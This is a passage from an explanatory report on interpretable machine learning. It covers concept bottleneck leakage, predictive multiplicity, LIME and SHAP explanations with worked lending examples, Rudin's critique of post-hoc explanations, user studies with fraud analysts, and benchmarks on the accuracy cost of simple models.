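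Overlapping inputs cause a related problem, because formulas with very different weights can give nearly the same scores. Suppose that a lender's data contain annual income (*a*) and monthly salary (*b*), rescaled so that they are nearly always equal. Then 2*a*, *a* + *b* and 5*a* − 3*b* all give nearly the same scores, but the last formula seems to penalise a high salary. The rotation in explainable boosting makes such extreme divisions of an effect less likely, but it also spreads the effect over several curves. In the readmission model, one patient's earlier hospital stays appeared in four inputs (ever, and in the last twelve, six and three months), which contributed 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 points. Together they tripled the patient's odds of returning, although no single plot showed more than a modest effect.

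Overlap between inputs also affects repairs. If a developer deletes the asthma input and retrains, inputs that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, may take over part of its effect. Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining avoids this, but leaves in place any part of the effect already in the wheezing curve. The reviewer has to check the related curves in either case.

When a model has pairwise terms, the curve for a single input may not show that input's full effect. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, while the combined term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest patients with cancer. A doctor who read only the age curve would underestimate these patients' risk. Terms with three or more inputs are harder to review because they have no convenient plot. Explainable boosting machines support them, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*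 (2025) notes, but leave them out of the plots of the overall model. The requirement should limit each term to two inputs and include the pairwise terms in the review.

### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models do not suit photographs or scans, because a curve for a single pixel means nothing. A concept bottleneck model is designed to have meaningful intermediate parts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions in sequence. The first predicts a set of concepts from the input, ĉ = *g*(*x*), and the second predicts the label from the concepts alone, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be "fluid around the lung" and "enlarged heart". If a radiologist sees that the model has wrongly predicted fluid, they can correct that concept, and the second function recalculates the diagnosis.

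This works only if each concept carries the information its name describes and nothing else. Most such models pass on a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and training can hide other information in that number, which researchers call leakage. The network might output 0.90 for fluid in patients from one hospital and 0.95 in patients from another where the disease is more common. The radiologist reads both as "fluid present", but the second function can use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classifies people as male or female and hides the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A user who corrects "young" also unknowingly erases the team name, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to age.

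Ordinary accuracy scores do not reveal leakage, since the concept predictions can be accurate and the extra information tends to help predict the label. The same paper proposes a direct check in which the developer takes the concepts least related to the label and trains a simple classifier on them twice, once with their true values and once with the model's predicted values. If the classifier does better with the predicted values, they must contain information that the concepts themselves do not.

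A low leakage score does not show that a model's output depends on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts carried about the label than the true concepts did. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and a fourth scored 0.002. The fourth scored low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The comparison used a single training run of each design, so the ranking of the other three is uncertain.

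Some designs explicitly add a second route from the input to the label to recover accuracy. Even *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such a bypass as a possible source of leakage. A stricter design rounds every concept to yes or no before the last step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes this remedy to Havasi and colleagues. Rounding leaves much less room for hidden information but discards how sure the network was about each concept.

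A team that adopts one of these models should forbid bypasses, run the leakage check, and test whether correcting a concept changes the output as an expert would expect. Even then, the step from image to concept remains opaque, so the model is decomposable only from the concepts onwards.

### When the training procedure matters

A team that trains a model once, reviews it thoroughly and then freezes it has little need for algorithmic transparency, because it can examine the finished model. A team needs algorithmic transparency when it deploys retrained models without reviewing them again, or when an auditor has to reproduce the model from the data.

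Logistic regression offers the strongest guarantee. Its training has the unique solution described in the first section, as long as the inputs do not separate the two outcomes perfectly. A small penalty on large weights ensures a unique solution in any case. Any correct program will find this solution, wherever it starts. If the weight for missed payments changes between March and April, the cause must be a change in the data or the settings, not randomness in training.

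Ordinary decision trees come with a much weaker guarantee. The same program will usually build the same tree from the same data, but nobody can say how far that tree is from the best one. The greedy method can fail even on a tiny problem. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs occur in four equally common combinations, and the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". Asking about either input alone leaves both branches evenly split, so a method that requires immediate improvement stops at once and gets half the cases wrong. A tree that asks about both inputs makes no errors. With the penalty of 0.01 per end point from the previous section, the first tree scores 0.51 and the second 0.04.

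An optimal tree method would find the second tree and prove it is the best. Such methods work only in restricted settings, because the number of possible trees grows quickly. A team that retrains every month should decide in advance what to do if the search doesn't finish by the deadline.

| Training procedure | What the team can promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One solution, which any correct program will find | Whether other inputs or another kind of model would do better |
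| Greedy decision tree | The same tree from the same program, data and settings | How much worse the tree is than the best one |
| Optimal decision tree | No permitted tree fits the training data better, if the search finishes | Whether several trees tie for best, and how long the search will take |

A proof that a tree is optimal doesn't guarantee that it is unique. If two optimal trees tie, two auditors using different programs may obtain different trees, each with a valid proof. An auditor who only wants to check past decisions needs neither guarantee, because a saved copy of the model is enough. One who has to confirm that the stated data produced the model must retrain it. She can retrain a logistic regression with her own software, but for a neural network she needs the original program, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) and perhaps the same hardware.

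Neither guarantee makes unattended retraining safe. If a supplier reverses the coding of "missed a payment", logistic regression will still find the unique best weights for the corrupted data. The team also needs automatic checks, such as a rule that blocks the new model if any weight changes sign. These checks are easiest to write when people can interpret each weight, so a team that retrains without review often needs decomposability too.

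### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Usually many models are almost equally accurate, so a proof that one is best can give the false impression that the data support only that model. Models in this group, called the Rashomon set, may treat the same person differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of one model that denies a loan that an equally accurate model would approve.

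Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people. Suppose each decides 10% of 10,000 loan applications wrongly. If they make the same 1,000 mistakes, they agree on everyone. If their mistakes do not overlap, they disagree about 2,000 people, or 20% of applicants. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes that error leaves room for disagreement between medical models. A patient's result may then depend only on the random seed used in training.

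*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) lists data selection and preparation, model type and objective among the choices that can lead equally accurate models to different predictions for the same person. Training that has a unique solution removes only the effect of the random seed. A logistic regression retrained on the same data will produce the same refusal for an applicant every time, but a version with one fewer input might approve her and be just as accurate. Algorithmic transparency makes her result reproducible, but the result still depends just as much on the developer's choices.

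Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend finding out how many people this affects by retraining the model with different seeds, settings and samples of the data, keeping the versions with comparable accuracy, and comparing their decisions for each person. Suppose a lender's deployed model approves an applicant, while seven of ten comparable versions approve her and three refuse her. By the definitions in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), the discrepancy from the deployed model is 3/10, or 30%. The pairwise disagreement is 47%, because 21 of the 45 possible pairs of versions disagree. If the versions estimate her risk of default at between 16% and 21%, the prediction range is 5 percentage points. The range shows whether the versions' estimates differ substantially or are close together but fall on either side of a 20% cut-off.

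Frohnapfel and colleagues also argue that the EU's AI Act requires providers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, and that conflict between models is a suitable measure. They propose that providers give this information to deployers, who could send cases where models conflict for human review. The relevant duties do not apply yet, so no court has tested this reading. The procedure is still useful to a lender because it identifies applicants for whom the model offers little basis for a decision. Earlier research cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* found that disagreement between models was greatest near the cut-off and disproportionately affected minority groups.

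Models that agree can still be wrong. In the pneumonia project, the rules and the logistic regression both made asthma look protective, as did the additive model two decades later, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. Methods that remove disagreement have the same limitation. In the experiments in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), for example, the Reconcile algorithm adjusts models until their predictions are almost identical. A fault that all the models share remains after the adjustment, and someone still has to inspect the models' parts to find it.

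### Whether a team has to choose between the two properties

Lipton argued in 2016 that choosing between a linear and a deep model often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability. Training is well understood for linear models, but to compete on accuracy they often need heavily engineered inputs that nobody can interpret. Deep networks can work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which remain meaningful. He cited his own work on medical records, where linear models came close to the performance of neural networks only by giving up decomposability.

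Lipton's definition of decomposability requires a model's inputs, parameters and calculations all to be understandable. A neural network can meet this requirement only for its inputs, because its millions of weights have no individual meaning, though researchers are trying to find meaningful parts inside trained networks, chiefly language models. Understandable inputs are still a real advantage for post-hoc explanations.

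For tabular data with named features, such as credit files, additive models have weakened the trade-off considerably. In a 2019 comparison by Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, explainable boosting machines matched or beat two popular boosted-tree methods on four of five datasets, using the original inputs. The method's developers ran the comparison with default settings, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Researchers also increasingly understand how these machines train. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, the predictions of its version of the algorithm converge to a fixed point. Logistic regression has a stronger guarantee that needs far weaker assumptions, but no one could guarantee as much for a deep network in 2016.

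For DNA, images and free text, there is still a trade-off, but it occurs within the decision tree, which gains decomposability by giving up algorithmic transparency. The DNA trees get their meaningful questions from a large language model, which proposes candidate properties and writes the code to compute them as the tree grows. A biologist can read every question in the finished tree, but nobody can predict which questions the language model will propose, and a second run may produce a different tree. A laboratory that reviews each tree before using it can accept this trade-off, but a service that retrains overnight and goes live in the morning cannot.

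## When an opaque model with explanations will do

If a lender's tree ensemble predicts well but nobody can follow it, and applicants only need to know why they were refused, the lender can keep the model and explain each output afterwards. It then has to judge the explanations instead of the model. They should be faithful to the model, useful for a task, and stable, meaning they change little across repeated runs and similar cases. Meeting one criterion doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a program that told every refused applicant "your income is too low" would be stable but often wrong.

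### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a lender's model uses only two facts about each applicant, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 20% or more. The figures are invented, and a real opaque model would have far more inputs.

| Missed a payment | Uses over 80% of available credit | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | Approve |
| Yes | No | 16% | Approve |
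| No | Yes | 24% | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 60% | Refuse |

An applicant with both facts on file has a risk of 60% and wants to know why.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case:

1. The program creates variants of the applicant by switching off one or more facts, and runs the opaque model on each. Here the variants have risks of 24%, 16% and 10%.
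2. It gives more weight to variants that are closer to the applicant. Suppose the applicant has a weight of 1, a variant with one change ½, and the variant with two changes ¼.
3. It finds the linear formula *g* that minimises Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *f*(*z*) is the opaque model's output for variant *z* and *π*(*z*) is the weight.

The result, in percentage points, is

risk ≈ −3.3 + 26 × (missed a payment) + 34 × (high credit use)

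High credit use therefore appears to matter more. With a real model, the program draws thousands of variants and limits the number of inputs in the formula.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. It divides the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose one applicant in five has missed a payment, half have high credit use, and the two facts are independent. The average prediction is then 21.2%. It rises to 38% if the program knows only that the applicant missed a payment, and to 31.2% if it knows only about the credit use. The contribution of each fact depends on which one the program takes into account first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

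| Order | Missed payment | High credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 38 − 21.2 = 16.8 | 60 − 38 = 22 |
| High credit use first | 60 − 31.2 = 28.8 | 31.2 − 21.2 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 22.8 | 16 |

For *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over all sets of the other inputs and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the program knows only the inputs in *S*. The values always add up to the prediction, here 21.2 + 22.8 + 16 = 60. LIME's formula has no such guarantee, and it gives this applicant 56.7%. But twenty inputs already have more than a million possible sets, so programs usually approximate the values. Many also assume that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful in credit files, where people who miss payments often have high balances too.

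A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it and alter future ones. One way to find them, used in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), is to generate variants of the case, keep those with a different outcome and choose the one with the fewest changes. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would be 24% and the lender would still refuse, but with lower credit use it would be 16% and the lender would approve.

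| Method | Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple formula best imitates the model near this case? | High credit use adds 34 points and a missed payment 26 |
| SHAP | How does each fact contribute to the gap between this prediction and the average? | The missed payment contributes 22.8 points and high credit use 16 |
| Counterfactual | What small change would have altered the decision? | Using less of the available credit |

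LIME and SHAP rank the two facts in opposite orders, although both calculations are correct. SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, and high credit use distinguishes this applicant less because it is common. If the lender instead compares the applicant with somebody who has neither fact on file, the SHAP values become 21 for the missed payment and 29 for high credit use, which reverses SHAP's ranking. Chen and colleagues point out that this choice of baseline is sometimes only implicit.

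A SHAP value is also easy to mistake for the amount a prediction would change if the input changed. The missed payment has a SHAP value of 22.8, but without it the applicant's risk would fall by 36 points, from 60% to 24%. Chen and colleagues warn against using SHAP values as if they were the weights of a local formula.

### Measuring faithfulness and stability

The methods explain different things, so they need different tests of faithfulness. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual test for a local approximation is how well it predicts the model's outputs for inputs near the case. For importance scores, the team changes the inputs and checks whether the prediction moves as the scores imply. For counterfactuals, it counts how often the proposed change alters the outcome.

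The LIME formula above has a typical error of 6.7 percentage points over the four weighted cases, and gives an applicant with neither fact a risk of −3.3%, which is impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this kind of error and showing it to the user. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case.

No single measure of explanation quality works for every model and setting. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains that one approach is to compare an explanation with the true importance of each input, which is rarely known outside artificial examples. Another is to retrain the model without the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, but a bank that can only query a vendor's model cannot do this. The bank can still verify counterfactuals by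 submitting the changed application.

Stability is easier to measure. LIME draws its variants at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling makes its explanations uncertain. A team can explain the same case twenty times with different random seeds and count how often the same three inputs rank highest. It can also compare explanations for nearly identical cases. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) includes stability among several axioms for comparing explanation methods, and applies them to LIME and SHAP on data about house prices and machine failures.

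A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Fixing LIME's random seed makes it return the same explanation every time, but doesn't make that explanation more faithful. Explanations for similar people should also differ if the model treats those people differently. In the example, high credit use raises the risk by 14 points for someone who has paid on time and by 44 points for someone who has missed a payment. The team should check the model's own outputs before attributing such a difference to the explanation method.

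### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so people could use the explanation instead, and the original model would have been interpretable. A simpler explanation must therefore misrepresent the model for some inputs. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who can't tell which ones are wrong has no reason to trust any of them.

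An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that forecasts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model could reproduce the forecasts fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant told "the model predicts your arrest because you are black" would be misinformed about how the forecast was calculated. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

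Even a correct explanation may omit too much. A saliency map shows which part of an image a network used, but not how the network used it. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Developers who show only the map for the right answer can make a poor model look sensible. When something goes wrong, the team has to troubleshoot both the original model and the explanation model.

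Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful because the model itself is the explanation. She also argues that using such models usually doesn't reduce accuracy, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### How far the argument reaches

The claim that an explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual is much narrower. "With lower credit use, the model would have approved you" is exactly true in the example, and the lender can verify it by running the model once more. It doesn't apply to other applicants, and it is incomplete because it omits the missed payment. Rudin could reply that applicants will infer too much from it, for instance that the missed payment did not matter, but the lender can test whether they do.

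An opaque model with explanations is enough for tasks that need only one well-tested fact about the model, such as a fault that justifies rejecting it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the messages kept for testing. LIME, a post-hoc explanation method, showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If a developer deletes the word, runs the classifier again and confirms the fault, that is enough reason to reject the classifier. Post-hoc explanations give better grounds for rejecting a model than for accepting it, because a hundred sensible explanations don't prove that the next one will be sensible.

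Chen and colleagues want all explanations to face the same tests. They hold that an explanation's origin may affect its quality but doesn't determine how it should be judged. They accept Rudin's description of post-hoc methods as summary statistics and ask when such statistics are useful. This is a good argument against banning the methods outright, but Rudin's position still has a practical advantage, because a lender with an opaque model has to keep proving that the model's explanations are faithful.

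*No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need explaining. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Their argument depends on the opaque model being better in practice, and it doesn't help a patient or borrower who has a legal right to reasons.

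### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They gave 39 tests to 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

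In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the right answer for each case.

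The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The data columns combine both tests, and the test columns combine both kinds of data.

| Method | What students saw | Reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five inputs | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | An if-then rule that holds near the case | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
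| Prototype | The most similar typical case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | Steps towards a case with the other output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant, with *p* = 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for prototypes. If no method had any effect, about one of these twenty comparisons would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the two successes are less certain than they look. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the study could also easily have missed moderate benefits. The prototype method is a separate neural network designed to produce its own explanations, so its success doesn't show that a team can add useful explanations to an existing opaque model. Only the result for LIME on personal records is encouraging for that purpose.

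Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. These ratings didn't predict whether a student then answered correctly. For the personal records, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. Students rated the composite explanations among the best, yet these brought no clear improvement. A team that chooses a method by asking users which explanations they like may therefore choose one that doesn't help them.

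Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's design, with people and language models as judges. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used only language models for its counterfactual test. The models were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values and 57.9% with an added written account, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.77). Language models are cheaper than human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can predict the output without using the explanation, so their scores can't replace a test with the intended users.

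### Conflicting and misleading explanations

Conflicts like the one between LIME and SHAP in the lending example are common. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. They considered explanations to disagree if the top inputs differed, were ranked differently or had opposite signs. They didn't expect the scores to match, because the methods use different scales.

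Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both. In the lending example with *k* = 2, LIME and SHAP have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top eleven words. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed much more on photographs divided into patches, with a feature agreement of 0.95. But when two other methods ranked individual pixels, the correlation between their rankings was almost zero (0.001). On tabular data, disagreement for a neural network was similar to or greater than disagreement for logistic regression.

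Few practitioners had a principled way to settle these conflicts. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they may measure different things. But the disagreement lets an organisation choose the explanation it prefers. A lender that picks its method or baseline after seeing the results can decide whether a refusal letter lists the missed payment or the credit use first.

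*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods give more similar results. This may spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model, so each still needs testing against it.

Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate methods such as LIME and SHAP to make a biased model appear fair. They also cite work on whether misleading explanations can persuade experts to deploy racially biased models. A bank should therefore never accept a vendor's explanations as proof that a model is fair. It should run the model on its own cases and compare decisions and error rates between groups.

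### Fraud analysts at work

People rarely have to predict a model's output as part of their job, so it matters more whether explanations improve their decisions. Two studies tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed purchases that an online retailer's model could not clearly classify as safe or fraudulent.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) measured how accurately analysts judged purchases, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts decided correctly in 62.0% of cases with the purchase data alone, in 51.0% when they also saw the model's score, and in 56.5% to 59.7% when they saw explanations as well. The explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, although none of them led to results significantly different from those with the score alone.

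In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 purchases for each condition. They also measured lost revenue, counting an undetected fraud as three times the value of the purchase and a wrongly refused purchase as 0.8 times its value. In two further conditions, the analysts saw explanations made up of random or irrelevant inputs.

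| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models) | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

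The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random inputs did about as well as real explanations. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision in 36% of cases with LIME and 24% with the score alone. The choice of measure also matters, because with LIME the analysts made the most correct decisions but lost the most revenue, though neither difference from the score alone was significant.

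With only three analysts, the study can't rule out a benefit for other people. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so they may have learned to ignore explanations before they reached the random and irrelevant inputs, which came last. And they reviewed only cases in which the model was unsure, where its explanations may be least informative. Still, the study is a better guide to deployment than the earlier one, and it gives a bank no grounds to assume that explanations will improve its officers' decisions.

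Some favourable results come from weaker comparisons. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than without either. The study did not test how well they predicted with the model's score but no explanations, so the score alone may account for the improvement.

### Conditions for using an opaque model

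These results suggest conditions a team should meet before relying on post-hoc explanations. The list is a synthesis of the evidence, and no one has tested it as a procedure.

| Condition | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| The need concerns individual decisions or a specific fact about the model | A target use case, and a written reason why the chosen method answers its question |
| The explanations are faithful in the cases where people rely on them | A rerun of the model for every counterfactual; approximation errors for each group of applicants, with a limit above which the lender withholds the explanation; results on test models with known faults |
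| The explanations are stable | The share of cases that keep the same main reasons under different random seeds, and a check of the model's outputs where similar cases get different reasons |
| Nobody can choose an explanation to suit the result | The method, baseline and settings, fixed before launch, and a record of later changes |
| The case for fairness does not rest on explanations | Decisions and error rates for each group, from tests by someone with direct access to the model |
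| The explanations help with the real task | A comparison with the score alone and with random explanations, using the costs that matter in practice |
| The opaque model is worth the extra work | A measured advantage over the best interpretable model the team could build |

A lender that only has to explain refusals could meet all of these conditions. The hospitals in the pneumonia project could not have met the first, because they needed to know that no effect like the one for asthma remained anywhere in the model.

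## Measuring what interpretability costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about how often an opaque model predicts better than the best interpretable model a team could have built.

### The dispute

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001, "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma and expected it in medical and financial data, among others. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, disagrees that the conflict is general, arguing that very sparse models predict about as well as complicated ones for most problems with tabular data (rows of cases, columns of named inputs) and noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if it stays partly random even when all the inputs are known. For example, two borrowers may have identical files, but only one loses a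 job and defaults.

Some of the disagreement is about which models count as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman meant linear models and the trees built by CART, the greedy method he helped develop in 1984. Breiman gave such trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin also counts additive models and optimised trees as simple, provided they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. So even if an ensemble beats logistic regression, an additive model may match the ensemble, because it can fit curves.

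Rudin came to this view through a project begun in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate overall. This is one project, described by an advocate of interpretable models, but it shows how interpretability can improve accuracy.

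### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a mathematical reason to expect accurate simple models. They define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in a family with

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + *θ*

where *L* is the error on the training data and *θ* is a small margin. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21%. The argument then has four steps:

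1. Take a complex family, such as all linear models, and a simpler family inside it, such as scorecards with a few whole-number points.
2. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance *δ* of it, so that the two give similar outputs.
3. Assume that the error is smooth, meaning that models with similar outputs have similar errors.
4. Count how many separate balls of radius *δ* fit inside the Rashomon set. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

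An artificial example shows why the size of the set of good models matters. Suppose the simple models are a random sample of the complex family. If one complex model in 100 is good, about 460 simple models give a 99% chance that at least one is good, because 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99. If only one in 1,000 is good, it takes about 4,600. Simple models are plentiful, since there are 46,656 ways to give six items between 0 and 5 whole points each, but they may not be scattered widely enough through the complex family.

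Even when the assumptions hold, the conclusion is only that simple models fall within the margin *θ*, so a margin of one percentage point still allows a loss of one point. "Simple" also means only that a model belongs to a smaller family, and staff may still be unable to use it.

A team usually can't verify the assumptions, and the Rashomon set that matters most depends on future cases. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest checking indirectly by running several standard algorithms. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large. It is then worth searching for a simple model, though this usually takes more computation than running the standard algorithms. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for this search. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions a competition whose organisers believed that no model could be both interpretable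 and accurate on their dataset, although such models exist.

### How noise narrows the gap

Outcomes that depend on people's lives are often noisy, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why noise favours simple models. Suppose two models are wrong on 10% and 14% of cases, and noise then reverses 20% of the recorded outcomes at random. The first model's error rises to 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%, and the second's to 28.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. The variance of the first model's errors, *p*(1 − *p*) for an error rate *p*, also rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

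Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. Developers who notice this through cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring the rest) tend to switch to a simpler family of models. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees. Simpler families also contain a larger share of models that perform close to the best one. The researchers found this pattern on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. Developers who switch therefore search a small family in which good models are relatively common, and some of those models may be even simpler.

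A large Rashomon set has a drawback too, because equally accurate models may decide differently about the same applicant.

### Images, audio and raw text

The argument is little help with images, audio and raw text. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its correct label is not random and noise does not hide the differences between models. The second assumption also fails, because no short formula based on individual pixels comes close to a good neural network. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. The same is true of recorded speech, where a single sound sample means as little as a single pixel.

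Some interpretable designs may still be accurate enough there. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, reports that image networks designed to reason from similar cases were as accurate as unconstrained ones. These are still deep networks that nobody could work through by hand, so the result only covers how making some of their parts meaningful affects accuracy.

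### What the benchmarks found

The 2026 comparison by Billa and colleagues is the broadest test of interpretable models on tabular data. It covered 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, and gave every method up to 50 tuning trials per setting. The study shows how much accuracy a team may lose by choosing the simplest interpretable model, but not how much it loses by rejecting an opaque one, because all sixteen methods tested were interpretable.

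Explainable boosting machines ranked first for numerical outcomes, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), an additive model built from small neural networks, and polynomial regression. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods ranked lower. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. A bank predicting whether borrowers will default may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing logistic regression, while one predicting how much it will recover has more reason to try an additive model.

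One study qualifies Rudin's criticism of CART. In it, optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary greedy trees and only slightly less accurate, but they took about a hundred times as long to train. The result isn't conclusive, because the study limited greedy trees to six levels and training to 300 seconds. Still, a team should assume that optimisation is more likely to make a tree smaller than to make it more accurate.

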